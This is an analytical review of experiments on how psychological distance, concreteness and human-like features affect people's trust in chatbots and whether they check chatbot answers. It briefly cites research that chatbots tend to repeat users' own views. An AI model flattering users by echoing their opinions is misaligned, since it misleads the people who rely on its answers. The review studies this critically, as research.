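Reimer, Mata and colleagues (2005), in *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion*, interpret the exam experiment differently. Students who expected to take the exam may still have relied on the source's expertise, but judged it from the arguments instead of the introduction. When Petty and colleagues asked students how qualified the author was, regardless of what he had said, their answers depended far more on the quality of the arguments than on who he was supposed to be. Reimer and colleagues then gave 100 psychology students an article about changes to their own degree. The strength of its arguments affected the students' attitudes, and the author's perceived expertise accounted for part of that effect. In follow-up studies, this pattern tended to be stronger among people who considered themselves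 non-experts.

When a question is relevant to someone, they may read the answer more closely but still not open another source. A worried patient, for example, might study a long and well-reasoned answer, conclude from its quality that the writer must know the subject, and stop there.

Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus go further and suggest that distance can make people more analytical. They argue that a remote issue arouses less emotion, and that calmer readers are more likely to notice that one moving story proves very little. They cite a review by Freling and colleagues in which anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when an issue was personally relevant, and less persuasive when it wasn't. This seems to conflict with the elaboration likelihood model if statistics are the stronger argument. Relevance may increase both the motivation to think and the emotion that interferes with thinking,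 and which effect is stronger could well differ between a university exam and a child with cancer.

Large replications have tested a related prediction of the model, that the quality of arguments matters more to people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* describes one with 2,365 people, part of Many Labs 3. Strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but the difference was not reliably larger among those who enjoy thinking hard. Petty and two colleagues replied that the procedure was flawed, and they obtained the predicted result with a revised one. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports that nine laboratories then repeated the revised procedure with 1,219 people and found the same effect, but much smaller.

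So the general model has survived, but with smaller effects than its early experiments suggested. These replications did not vary personal relevance, so they leave open how much it would matter today whether an exam was next year or in ten years. The evidence for the original effect was not overwhelming, since the change in the source's influence only just reached statistical significance. In *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?*, Kerr, Schultz and colleagues also question the model's relevance to digital advertising, based on a replication.

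### Closeness to the source

News about a distant subject often comes from a distant source. A reader in Leeds, for example, may never have heard of the Osaka newspaper behind a story. People tend to trust communicators who seem similar to themselves. If distance lowers the reader's trust in the source, the reader should be more inclined to check the report.

Kaňková, Saumer and colleagues (2023), in *I am Young, Why Should I Vaccinate?*, tested part of this idea. They showed 410 Australians aged 16 to 26 tweets urging vaccination against COVID-19. The supposed author was an epidemiologist or immunologist who worked either in Australia or for the World Health Organization and wrote in an empathetic or aggressive tone. The researchers expected the international expert to feel more distant and therefore less credible.

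They found no support for the first step, that an international expert would feel more distant in either tone. But the statistic they give tests something else, whether the effect of the expert's workplace depended on tone. The comparison was also odd, since the World Health Organization is prestigious as well as international, and many Australians may not think of it as foreign. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether remote experts seem less credible.

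Kaňková and colleagues found that participants who felt more distant from the expert rated the expert as less credible. They measured distance by asking participants how similar the expert seemed to them, rather than assigning participants to feel similar or dissimilar. Someone who dislikes an aggressive doctor will probably say both that the doctor is untrustworthy and that they have nothing in common. The correlation could mean that distance lowers trust, that distrust creates distance, or that irritation causes both.

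A source can also be far from the reader and close to the subject. In *Expertise Relates to Spatial Distance*, a dissertation with 532 participants, Friedrich (2023) found that people attribute more expertise to someone physically close to a relevant object. They assume, for instance, that a person near a car knows more about cars than a person further away. In the last study, communicators close to the object also changed people's attitudes more. The reader in Leeds might therefore trust an Osaka reporter less for being a stranger but more for being near the events. Both effects would reverse if a local paper in Leeds reported the same story. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for news.

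### From belief to checking

None of these experiments counted how often people checked information. Sungur and colleagues used a single rating of believability, and Henderson and colleagues ratings of truth. Kim and colleagues asked for opinions of a candidate, Petty and colleagues for opinions of an exam, and Kaňková and colleagues for impressions of an expert. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus asked how likely people were to donate. The students in Missouri couldn't have checked anything, since they were sitting in cubicles with headphones on.

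In the online experiment by Henderson and colleagues, nine of the 237 participants admitted to using technology to help them answer, and another six got suspiciously many answers right. Henderson and colleagues removed all 15, which was right for a study of how people judge statements when they lack the facts. But this excluded the checking this report is about, which was also too rare to compare between near and distant statements.

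Belief ratings are a poor substitute for measuring checking, because people who believe a story more don't necessarily check it less. Someone who is certain that a story is false has as little reason to look it up as someone who is certain that it's true. People probably check most when they are unsure and care about the answer. In the experiment by Sungur and colleagues, abstract thinking raised the average belief rating of the Suriname story from just below the middle of the scale to somewhat above it. That might reduce checking a little, or it might make no difference, because few Americans have any reason to investigate a birth in Suriname.

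The second premise therefore has little support in the form the argument needs. Abstract thinking doesn't consistently make people less critical, and the evidence that it does so for distant subjects comes from small experiments. The lower relevance of distant subjects is a better reason to expect people to check answers about them less, but relevance would have this effect even if people pictured Osaka's buses in detail. It therefore belongs to *k* in the earlier formula, the effect of distance that doesn't depend on abstraction.

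## An experiment on near and far questions put to a chatbot

The third premise is that distance changes how people judge a chatbot's answers, as it is supposed to change how they judge news stories and campaign statements. The closest test is the travel-planning experiment that Yang and colleagues published in 2025 at CHI, a leading human-computer interaction conference. Participants rated a chatbot as more credible than web search when a trip was distant, but not when it was near. About half of this change came from falling trust in web search rather than growing trust in the chatbot.

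### The task and the reasoning behind it

The participants were 128 adults living in the United States, with an average age of about 38. They were divided into eight groups of 16, and each group planned a one-week holiday abroad that was either near or far on one of the four dimensions of distance. Participants were to choose two or three cities and look for local food, natural attractions and historic buildings.

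Everyone first used web search, on a page the researchers had built with Google's search service, to write a travel plan of at least 100 words. They rated the tool, then planned a trip to a second country with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and rated that. Finally, they said which tool they would choose for a similar task and why.

The researchers varied one dimension at a time and kept the others neutral. The neutral trip was one the participants would take themselves, next month, to a nearby country. The nearby countries were Mexico and Cuba, and the faraway ones were Egypt and Sudan.

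Participants rated accuracy, authenticity and believability on sliders from 1 to 100, and the researchers averaged the three ratings into a credibility score. They also measured ease of use, usefulness and enjoyment on seven-point scales, because these influence which tool people choose, according to a standard model of technology adoption.

Yang and colleagues had two reasons to expect distance to favour the chatbot. The first is that web search returns a list of detailed pages, which should suit concrete thinking, while a chatbot returns a summary, which should suit abstract thinking. The second, about credibility, is more speculative. They cite research suggesting that chatbots tend to repeat users' own views, and that people find information more credible when it agrees with them. If people who think abstractly look mainly for support for their views, they should find such a chatbot especially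 credible. But someone who asks for a holiday plan with lakes and old churches in Cuba has not expressed an opinion that the answer could confirm.

### The credibility ratings

The table gives the average credibility rating in each of the eight groups.

| Distance | Near and far versions | Chatbot, near | Chatbot, far | Web search, near | Web search, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Mexico and Cuba; Egypt and Sudan | 75.5 | 76.4 | 83.0 | 70.7 |
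| Time | next week; next year | 70.8 | 77.9 | 76.9 | 71.2 |
| Social | close friend; forum user | 78.9 | 85.2 | 80.7 | 70.3 |
| Likelihood | tickets booked; only a possibility | 74.4 | 87.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |
| Average | | 74.9 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 71.6 |

The October 2024 preprint by Yang and colleagues gives web search figures of 59.3 for the near spatial group and 56.9 for the far one. Neither can be right, because the preprint's appendix reports accuracy, authenticity and believability separately, and all six averages lie between 69 and 86. The table therefore uses the average of the three components for each group. This correction reverses the result for the near group, since the chatbot is well ahead of web search in the preprint's text but about eight points behind when the components are averaged.

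On average, the chatbot trailed web search by 4.1 points when trips were near and led by 10.2 when they were far, a shift of 14.3 points. The chatbot's rating rose by 6.9 points and web search's fell by 7.4, so slightly more than half of the shift came from the drop in web search's rating.

The relative sizes of the chatbot's gain and web search's loss varied between dimensions. For spatial distance, the chatbot gained less than one point, while web search lost more than 12. For likelihood, the chatbot gained 13 points and web search lost only one. Trust in chatbots alone would not easily explain both results.

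The fall in web search ratings also counts against the second premise. If distance made people less critical of information in general, they should have rated both tools as more credible as distance increased. It seems more likely that each tool suited some trips better than others. Usefulness ratings followed the same pattern as credibility ratings. From near to far, the chatbot's rating rose from about 5.8 to 6.4 out of 7, while web search's fell from 5.7 to 5.0. People who find a tool helpful may rate it highly on everything, including accuracy, without thinking much about whether its answers are true.

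### Did distance change the gap?

Yang and colleagues compared the two tools separately within each group. The chatbot's lead in credibility was statistically significant in the far groups, and they concluded that distance had increased it. That conclusion doesn't follow from these separate comparisons. Suppose one group prefers the chatbot by 5 points (95% interval -1 to 11) and another by 7 (1 to 13). Only the second result is significant, but the two-point difference between the groups could easily be chance. To show that distance matters, researchers have to compare the chatbot's lead in the near groups with its lead in the far groups.

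The preprint also appears to use a more lenient test for the far groups. Its p-values match two-sided tests for the near groups but one-sided tests for the far groups. One-sided tests count only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. For example, the preprint reports p = 0.025 for the chatbot's advantage in ease of use when the trip was next year, but a two-sided test would have given 0.049. Most of the credibility results would still be significant in two-sided tests, but the contrast between near and far looks sharper than it should.

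The published averages and test statistics are enough to approximate the missing comparison. The shift of 14.3 points has a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 19, so chance is a poor explanation for it. Yang and colleagues' argument was faulty, but their data support the conclusion that the gap changed.

The evidence about the chatbot alone is much weaker. Its ratings rose by 6.9 points, with an interval from about 0.5 to 13, while those for web search fell, with an interval from about 1 to 14. The gap between the tools is easier to measure than either change because each person rated both, so a habit of rating everything highly doesn't affect it. The near and far ratings of the chatbot came from different people, and the groups of 16 are too small to be very informative individually. Even the largest increase, 13 points for likelihood, has an interval that includes zero.

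Yang and colleagues make the same kind of inference about the components of credibility. In the far groups, the chatbot's lead in accuracy was significant for all four dimensions, but its lead in authenticity was significant only for social distance and likelihood. They suggest that people judge authenticity by looking at sources, which the chatbot didn't provide. This is plausible, and if true, distance doesn't remove people's doubts about where an answer came from. But the average lead was 8.5 points for authenticity and 11.2 for accuracy, which is not much of a difference in groups this small.

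### What else differed between near and far trips

The scenarios for time and likelihood changed more than psychological distance. Participants who were leaving next week read that it was important to decide on their itinerary soon, while those leaving next year read that they were in no rush and were just doing a preliminary search. An experimenter could have changed only the date. The likelihood scenarios, about booked and unbooked tickets, contained similar instructions. The far groups were therefore given a lighter task, for which a quick summary is a sensible choice and a list of links is a nuisance.

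The social groups differed in what was at stake, since most people care more about spoiling a friend's holiday than a stranger's. In the spatial groups, the countries differed in more than their distance from the United States. Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid destinations popular with Americans so that participants would know little about the places, but Mexico is the foreign country Americans visit most. Egypt is less familiar, and Sudan has been at war since April 2023, which makes a holiday there next month implausible. Any of these differences could have affected how credible people found the search results or the chatbot.

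The choice of countries can't explain the overall result, though. The other six groups all planned trips to Mexico and Cuba, and the shift between their near and far versions averaged 14.6 points, about the same as for all eight groups. The differences in urgency and stakes are a bigger problem because they affect those six groups.

#### Web search always came first

No group used the chatbot before web search. Yang and colleagues explain that web search is widely familiar and served as a baseline, and that using a different country for each tool kept the first search from influencing the second.

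Changing the country prevented participants from reusing facts about Mexico in their plan for Cuba, but it couldn't prevent fatigue, practice or comparison with the tool they had just used. It also meant that participants always used web search for Mexico and the chatbot for Cuba. If GPT-4 happened to be good on Cuba, or the search results on Mexico were poor, the chatbot would have had an advantage unrelated to the type of tool.

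Much of the effect of the fixed order cancels out when near groups are compared with far ones. If everyone rates the second tool a little more generously, for example, its ratings rise equally at both distances, and the gap between the tools still changes by the same amount from near to far. The fixed order therefore weakens the claim that people find chatbots more credible than web search at a given distance more than it weakens the claim that distance changes the gap.

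The fixed order could still bias the shift if the effect of coming second depends on distance. Participants in the far groups had just rated web search as less useful and less credible than the near groups had, so they may have welcomed the chatbot partly because web search had been tedious. This can't explain the fall in web search ratings, since people gave those before using the chatbot, but it could explain the rise in chatbot ratings, which is the part that matters for over-trust. Half the participants should have started with the chatbot to show how much of the rise remained without the comparison.

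### Choosing the chatbot is different from trusting it

At the end, 45 of the 64 people in the near groups preferred the chatbot, compared with 56 of the 64 in the far groups. This comparison is a direct one between near and far, and Yang and colleagues report p = 0.026. The increase is 17 percentage points, with an interval from about 3 to 31. (They go on to recommend that search systems answer distant questions with a chatbot's summary and near ones with a list of links.)

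Preferring the chatbot is weak evidence of trusting it. The near groups rated web search as slightly more credible, yet 70% of them still chose the chatbot. The obvious reason is convenience. Across all groups, 58 people mentioned the lower workload, 43 the speed and 43 having information gathered in one place, while only 12 preferred the chatbot because they thought it more reliable or accurate.

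Some of these comments fit the idea that people use a chatbot to avoid checking. One participant liked not having to look through several web pages and "potentially run into misinformation", and expected the chatbot's answers to be trustworthy. However, reading several sources is how most people would discover that an answer was wrong.

Twelve other participants favoured web search because it showed them images or let them judge where information came from. One of them wanted to see how recent the information was, and another found the chatbot easier but "just not reliable enough for me". Nine people proposed using both tools, although the researchers had asked them to pick one, and six of the nine said they would use web search to confirm the chatbot's answer. One described travel planning as a "big picture" task, for which a chatbot was good at producing ideas, but would then have used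 web search for specifics and to validate the answer, so a person can evidently take a broad view of a question and still intend to check.

Six of the 128 participants mentioned checking, but nobody asked the other 122, so we can't estimate how many would check. Yang and colleagues also don't break the comments down by distance, so it is unclear whether people with a near trip wanted sources more often. And it is easy to say one would check in an experiment where nobody will actually take the flight.

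Visible sources may not lead to much checking either. For a newer study, *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel a need to check them. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources as the assistant. The study was small and didn't vary distance, but it suggests that users who complain about missing sources may be satisfied once they see some, without opening them.

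### No measure of checking or accuracy

Yang and colleagues did not measure whether participants checked the chatbot's answers. They built their own search page to monitor how people searched, and offering a similar page alongside the chatbot would have let them record attempts to verify its claims. But participants used the tools one after the other and for different countries, so they couldn't use their searches about Mexico to check what the chatbot later told them about Cuba. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that people check less when a question is distant.

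It doesn't show over-trust either, because the researchers neither varied nor scored the accuracy of the answers. A rating of 82 could be too high or too low, depending on how many of the chatbot's claims were true. Participants could also ask whatever they liked, so the far groups may have asked different questions. GPT-4 was probably more reliable on which Cuban cities have colonial architecture than on next Tuesday's bus times. If people planning for next year asked more questions like the one about architecture, they may have been right to rate the answers as more credible.

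To detect over-trust, the researchers could have given both groups the same answers, some of them false, and recorded how credible each group found the false ones. To find out whether one group checked less, they would also have needed to give participants a way to look things up.

### A larger experiment by the same team

No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. The same laboratory has since published a larger one that avoids several of the first one's problems. In the larger experiment, distance alone had no effect on the chatbot's credibility.

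In *Fit Matters*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) recruited 464 people in the United States and dropped web search. Some imagined going to Mexico either next week or next year, and others imagined going next month to either Mexico or Thailand. The scenarios no longer said whether the trip was urgent. Everyone sent an imitation of ChatGPT the same prewritten message, which asked what they should know before they went. It returned either a general overview of about 100 words or a detailed answer of about 300 words, with opening hours, prices and addresses. Half the answers also contained images. Participants then wrote a short travel plan and rated the answer.

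The researchers first asked participants how near or far the trip felt on a scale from 1 to 7. As intended, next year felt further away than next week (4.73 against 3.21), and Thailand felt further away than Mexico (4.73 against 3.82). Participants later rated the credibility of the answer, also out of 7.

| Answer | Near trip | Far trip |
|---|---|---|
| General overview | 5.24 | 5.56 |
| Detailed answer | 5.56 | 5.26 |
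| Average | 5.40 | 5.41 |

The average ratings for near and far trips differ by 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from roughly -0.15 to 0.17. In the first experiment, the chatbot's rating rose by about 0.4 standard deviations from near to far. An effect of that size would have raised the rating here by about a third of a point, which is outside the interval.

People did find answers more credible when the level of detail suited the trip (d = 0.36). This is better evidence of fit than the earlier experiments with news items and campaign statements, because the sample was larger and the result held for both near and distant trips. But construal level theory isn't needed to explain the result. Someone leaving next week can use opening hours, while someone leaving next year can do without them because they may change. This simpler explanation seems preferable, given how little distance affected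 abstraction in the large replications.

Fit might also explain why the chatbot gained credibility in the first experiment. Participants there wrote their own questions, so people with a distant trip could ask for a general overview and get one, while people leaving next week may have wanted current details that GPT-4 couldn't supply. This advantage would disappear once everyone received the same answers. The 2026 experiment also left out social distance and likelihood, and likelihood had produced the largest rise in the chatbot's rating in the first experiment. The average rise for time and space alone was only four points in that experiment and could have been chance, so the two experiments don't necessarily conflict.

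The 2026 experiment didn't measure whether people checked answers either. Participants could send only one message, so they couldn't ask the chatbot for evidence. Yang and colleagues counted words in the travel plans as a sign of how people were thinking. When the answer suited the trip, people used slightly more tentative words such as "might" and "perhaps" (0.22 per plan against 0.12) and fewer definite ones such as "will" and "booked" (1.06 against 1.33). They interpret this as a greater willingness to weigh alternatives. If they are right, people were more open-minded in the same groups that found the answers more credible. But most plans contained no tentative words, and someone who writes that they might visit a pyramid hasn't necessarily questioned the opening hours the chatbot gave.

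## Evidence that people trust machines less on abstract matters

Yang and colleagues expected distance to favour chatbots because a chatbot's summary suits abstract thinking. Marketing research suggests nearly the opposite: people think machines are good at practical details and bad at reasons and values, so they would trust a chatbot less on abstract matters. If so, abstract thinking may make people more wary of chatbots instead of less critical, and the third premise would fail.

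### Why people might trust a machine's instructions but not its reasons

The main statement of this view is *Artificial Intelligence and Persuasion* (2020), by the marketing researchers TaeWoo Kim and Adam Duhachek. They apply construal level theory to the source of a message instead of its subject. When a doctor recommends sunscreen, people can easily imagine why, since doctors want their patients to stay healthy. Most people don't think a machine has goals of its own, so they focus on how it does its job. Thinking about how something is done is a low level of construal, and Kim and Duhachek argue that a machine is therefore more persuasive when its message is also about how to do something. Their experiments, with 1,668 participants in total, supported this.

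Boston University's *Artificial intelligence and persuasion* (2020), a summary of the research, describes one of the experiments. Participants browsed one of four websites about using sunscreen to prevent skin cancer, then said whether they intended to use it. The advice came from either a human doctor or IBM's AI system Watson, and it explained either how to use sunscreen (apply it 30 minutes before going out) or why (it keeps skin healthy). The "how" message was significantly more persuasive than the "why" message when the adviser was Watson, but the type of message made no difference when the adviser was the doctor.

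Kim and Duhachek also tested their explanation by telling some participants that an AI followed if-then rules and others that it used a neural network resembling the human brain, as they describe in a later review, *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Behavior*. Among participants told the AI worked like a brain, the advantage of "how" messages shrank and "why" messages became more persuasive. This fits the idea that people doubt a machine's reasons because they don't think machines can have reasons.

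Another possibility is that people distrust machines on matters of opinion, whether abstract or not. The review cites a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues, which found that people preferred algorithms for tasks with measurable outcomes and avoided them for tasks that rely on intuition. The two explanations often lead to the same prediction, but they differ in some cases. Some "why" questions, such as why the sky is blue, have factual answers, so people should be happy to ask a chatbot about them if opinion is the problem. Which of two jokes is funnier is a concrete but subjective question, and people prefer joke recommendations from other people.

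The pattern may also depend on what the message promotes. *Persuasiveness of artificial intelligence versus human influencers* (Lee, 2023) compared human and AI influencers, who promote products on social media. For practical products, the AI influencers were about as persuasive as humans with concrete messages but less persuasive with abstract ones. This pattern didn't appear for products people buy for pleasure.

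### Chatbots that ask for donations

*When AI Chatbots Ask for Donations* (Sun and Si, 2025) reports four experiments, one of them in the United Kingdom, with 1,256 people in total. Participants read an appeal from either a chatbot with an AI icon or a human representative with a photograph. In the first experiment, about planting trees, the abstract appeal referred to hearts willing to sow seeds and a greener planet for future generations. The concrete appeal described a project that would plant a million saplings in the Kubuqi Desert and send two forestry workers to monitor them. Participants then rated their trust in the charity from 1 to 7.

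| Experiment | Chatbot, abstract | Chatbot, concrete | Human, abstract | Human, concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree planting | 5.45 | 5.78 | 5.65 | 5.32 |
| School costs | 4.97 | 5.84 | 5.22 | 5.38 |
| Clean water (UK) | 4.22 | 5.03 | 4.70 | 4.59 |
| School costs, second experiment | 5.14 | 5.92 | 5.60 | 5.46 |

In all four experiments, people trusted the charity more when the chatbot's appeal was concrete than when it was abstract, with effects between about d = 0.4 and 0.8. When a human representative made the appeal, concreteness did not reliably increase trust, and in the tree-planting experiment it slightly reduced it. People also rated the chatbot itself as more credible when its appeal was concrete. In the last experiment, these ratings averaged 5.89 for the concrete appeal and 5.14 for the abstract one.

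The results are less clear on whether people trust a chatbot less than a human on abstract matters. With abstract appeals, the chatbot was significantly behind in only two of the four experiments, by just under half a point. With concrete appeals, it was ahead by about 0.45 points every time. These experiments are therefore better evidence that people trust machines more on concrete matters than that they trust them less on abstract ones. (Willingness to donate is a less reliable guide here, because the article gives identical figures for the human representative in the second and third experiments, to three decimal places.)

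The abstract answers were also less informative. In the second experiment, a potential donor asks whether the charity uses donations transparently. The concrete reply promises a detailed account of what each donation bought and mentions annual reports on the website. The abstract reply says that every penny represents a kindness, which the charity honours. Many people would find that evasive. Participants were more forgiving when a human gave the same reply, so evasiveness can't fully explain the results. But an evasive reply from a machine may look canned, and people could distrust it for that reason, whatever they believe about whether machines have goals.

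The concrete replies gave people something to check, which may be partly why people trusted them. A charity that publishes the GPS coordinates of its wells seems to have little to hide. But participants read a scripted conversation and couldn't look at the reports, so we can't tell from their higher ratings whether they would have checked. Offering evidence could even reduce checking if it reassures people enough, as citations did for some of the Copilot users Seymour and colleagues observed.

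In the last experiment, Sun and Si added a chatbot with a photograph of a person and the label "AI Customer Service". With the abstract appeal, trust in the charity rose from 5.14 to 5.78, slightly above the 5.60 for the human representative. The concrete appeal no longer had an advantage. Kim's experiments had a similar result, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). Human-like features or a human name helped an AI persuade people with reasons. Many assistants have human names or voices, so any penalty for abstract answers may be small in practice.

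### Whether a human-like assistant feels closer

A human face might also increase trust by making a chatbot feel less distant. Ahn, Kim and Sung (2021) found in *AI-powered recommendations* that people feel more psychologically distant from AI recommenders than from human ones. This distance is from the source of the answer rather than the subject of the question.

In *Human vs. machine-like representation in chatbot mental health counseling*, Park, Chung and Lee (2024) had 385 adults in the United States spend five to ten minutes with a chatbot counsellor that had either a human or a robot face. Participants answered the chatbot's questions by clicking buttons, and it wasn't a large language model. Both versions ended with the same advice, such as eating balanced meals and getting enough sleep. People who saw the human face felt closer to the counsellor (d of about 0.4), trusted it more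 (about 0.5) and were more inclined to follow its advice (5.69 against 5.34 out of 7, or d = 0.45).

The face made people more willing to rely on the chatbot, even though the advice was identical and so no more accurate. This could plausibly lead to over-trust, but the advice was harmless and the researchers measured only intentions.

It is less certain that closeness caused the trust. Park and colleagues assigned the faces at random, but they measured closeness and trust afterwards with similar questions, and the two were strongly correlated (0.72). People may have felt close to the counsellor because they trusted it, or liked the human version better and rated it higher on everything.

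Chen, Wang and Qiu (2026), in *Who is more trustworthy?*, reported much larger effects for medical triage, in which patients describe their symptoms and learn what kind of care they need. In four experiments, they showed screenshots of consultations to 976 people recruited through a Chinese survey platform. In the first, 191 people read about a patient with persistent headaches. The human and AI versions of the consultation differed only in the triage doctor's name and picture, but trust averaged 6.09 out of 7 for the human and 5.04 for the AI. The difference is about two standard deviations, so almost everyone in the human group gave a higher rating than the AI group's average.

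The size of this gap is a reason for caution. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants, which found no average difference between AI and human communicators in their influence on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour. Medicine may be an exception because mistakes are more serious. But Chen and colleagues also made the doctor's identity very prominent and excluded anyone who misidentified it, so many participants could probably guess the experiment's purpose.

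Chen and colleagues estimate that closeness accounted for about 60% of the trust gap in the headache experiment. But their closeness questionnaire asked whether the doctor could understand the patient's true needs and empathize with the situation. Someone who says no to both already doubts the doctor's ability, so it isn't surprising that the answers predicted trust.

In the second experiment, an AI doctor with a human photograph and a first-person introduction felt almost as close as a human doctor (5.59 against 5.69, where higher scores mean closer). A more impersonal AI scored 3.99. The third experiment found that this depended on the illness:

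| Triage doctor | Sore throat and cough | Possible HIV infection |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.34 | 5.64 |
| Human-like AI | 5.38 | 3.98 |
| Impersonal AI | 3.36 | 2.91 |

The human-like AI's advantage over the impersonal one shrank by nearly half when a patient might have HIV. So if closeness encourages people to trust chatbots too much, the effect may be weaker for serious or private questions. Human-like features can also make a machine seem less sincere when it is selling something, as *Humans Vs. Service Robots as Social Actors in Persuasion Settings* reports from five experiments with robot salesclerks.

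### One abstract question and one concrete question

Suppose someone who may visit Egypt next year asks a chatbot why the country is worth visiting and how to get from Cairo airport to the city centre. Kim and Duhachek's argument implies that the traveller will find the chatbot more convincing on how to get to the city centre, whenever the trip is. Yang and colleagues' reasoning implies that the traveller will find it more convincing on why to visit, because someone whose trip is far off should think abstractly and welcome a general answer.

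In the larger experiment by Yang's team, people rated general overviews and detailed answers as almost equally credible (5.40 and 5.41 out of 7, averaged over near and far trips). Based on Kim and Duhachek's argument, we would expect people to find the detailed answers more credible. But an overview of Mexico is mostly a shorter collection of facts, without the appeals to values that people seem to find odd from a machine.

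The original travel-planning study compared a chatbot with web search, while Kim and Duhachek's marketing research compared AI with people, so the findings conflict less than the two theories suggest. A traveller might trust a chatbot's opinion of Egypt less than a friend's but more than a page of search results. People presumably don't think search engines have goals either, so Kim and Duhachek's argument gives no reason to expect search engines to be more credible than chatbots.

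#### Persuasion and requested information

The sunscreen website and the charity chatbots were meant to persuade people, whereas the travellers had asked for help. People have reason to question the motives of anyone who wants their money, and an appeal to kindness from a machine that presumably feels no kindness may seem manipulative.

People asking for information might trust a machine more because it seems to have no motives. UTS describes another of Kim's experiments, in which somebody has 100 dollars and offers the participant 20. If the participant refuses, neither gets anything. People often reject such offers as unfair, but they were much more likely to accept when an AI made the offer. Kim thinks this is because they don't suspect an algorithm of trying to exploit them. He worries that a lender could use this to get customers to accept an unfair interest rate. The belief that machines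 have no goals may make a chatbot both less inspiring and less suspect, and the lack of suspicion probably matters more when someone only wants to know about airport buses.

The marketing experiments also measured intentions, which may exaggerate the disadvantage of machines. In Huang and Wang's meta-analysis, AI was less effective than humans at changing people's intentions, but not at changing their behavior.

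#### Abstract messages and distant subjects

The sunscreen and charity experiments varied the wording of the message, not whether its subject was near or distant. Calderon and colleagues found that distance has little effect on how abstractly people think. So people may dislike abstract answers from chatbots without being warier of chatbots on distant subjects.

The clean-water experiment is weak evidence that distance matters little here. The charity worked in sub-Saharan Africa, far from the British participants, so an abstract appeal should have suited the subject if *Abstract Mindsets Increase Believability of Spatially Distant Online Messages* is right about fit. Yet concrete details from the chatbot raised trust by 0.81 points, about as much as in the first experiment on school costs (0.87), where Chinese participants read about children in their own country. The comparison is rough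 because the two experiments also differed in participants and messages.

### Whether beliefs about machines have changed

Kim and Duhachek presented their argument in October 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT, in a working paper titled *The Impact of Artificial Agents on Persuasion*. Their results are a reason to expect the effect to fade, since it weakened when people believed that an AI worked like a brain. Chatbots now run on neural networks, and people can ask them for the reasons behind almost anything.

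The charity experiments suggest the effect had not disappeared by 2025. Some of the chatbots had names such as CharityGPT, so participants were probably thinking of modern systems. They still trusted these chatbots more when the appeals were concrete. Sun and Si acknowledge that beliefs may be changing and that people who see AI as highly sophisticated may be less resistant to its abstract appeals. They did not measure their participants' experience with AI.

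In Chen and colleagues' fourth experiment, people with a low opinion of AI trusted the human doctor more than the AI by 1.46 points, compared with 0.47 points among people with a high opinion of AI. Part of this difference comes from the scale, because people with a high opinion of AI rated the human doctor 6.19 out of 7, which left little room for a larger lead. In standard deviations, the lead shrank only from about 1.5 to 1.2. The questionnaire used to divide the two groups also included questions about whether AI was reliable and safe, so it partly measured trust in AI.

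Comparing enthusiasts with sceptics at one time doesn't show whether the public as a whole has changed. Chen and colleagues also didn't vary how abstract the advice was. A more direct test would repeat the sunscreen experiment with the original messages and a current chatbot in place of Watson. If people now find its reasons as persuasive as its instructions, Kim and Duhachek's findings would no longer be a good guide to how people judge chatbots.

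## What predicts checking in experiments with chatbots

The fourth premise is that people check a chatbot's answer less when they find it more credible. Yazan and colleagues recorded in unusual detail whether people check. Most of their participants either looked outside the chatbot for every question or never did. This suggests that the question itself doesn't have a large effect on checking, but none of the questions was close to the participants' own lives, so the result has little bearing on distance.

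Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer and links to sources, and the chatbot's answer was wrong for three of the six questions, chosen at random. A button below the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. They had installed a browser extension that recorded the address of each page they visited during the task.

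A log like this is more reliable than asking people afterwards whether they checked, but the extension couldn't track activity on a phone or in a separate browser window, and participants could delete addresses from the record. It also couldn't show whether someone had read a page they opened.

### Always or never

Eighty-two people opened at least one non-AI site for each of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 opened one for only some questions. On average, participants opened such a site for 55% of questions. If everyone had a 55% chance of opening one for each question, about six people would have done so for all six questions and about two for none.

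Yazan and colleagues fitted a model that separates differences between people from differences between questions. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that someone opens a site divided by the chance that they don't. The variance between people was 28.5, and the variance between questions was 0.00. Models of this kind conventionally assign a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, to chance variation from one occasion to the next, so the share due to people is

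28.5 / (28.5 + 0.00 + 3.29) ≈ 0.90

Differences between people account for about 90% of the variation not explained by the model's other variables, such as trust in chatbots. In this model, someone whose tendency to open outside sites is one standard deviation above average is more than 99% likely to open one for any given question, and someone one standard deviation below average is less than 1% likely.

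The figure of 28.5 is probably not precise. When most people always or never do something, a model can fit their behaviour only if the estimated differences between them are very large, and the size of the estimate depends on assumptions about how those differences are distributed. The pattern is still obvious from the raw counts.

The raw counts also confirm that checking barely differed between questions. For each question, between 108 and 111 of the 199 participants opened an outside site. Because everyone answered all six questions, a difference of more than about five percentage points between any two would probably have stood out from chance. The questions covered finance, geography, law and biology, and participants found some much harder to answer correctly than others, so any large effect of subject matter or difficulty on checking should have been visible.

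### Why six trivia questions are weak evidence on distance

All six questions were trivia, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Participants rated their familiarity with each topic at about 2 out of 7. If distance reduces checking, it may have done so about equally for all six questions, and the variance between questions would still be zero. The lack of variance therefore doesn't rule out an effect of distance.

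Participants also had very little money at stake. They earned ten pence per question on top of an hourly rate, so few checks were worth even a minute. Those who checked anyway may have thought searching was part of the job, since the page had a search button and they had just installed an extension to record their browsing. Most people who began the survey left when they learned about the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical.

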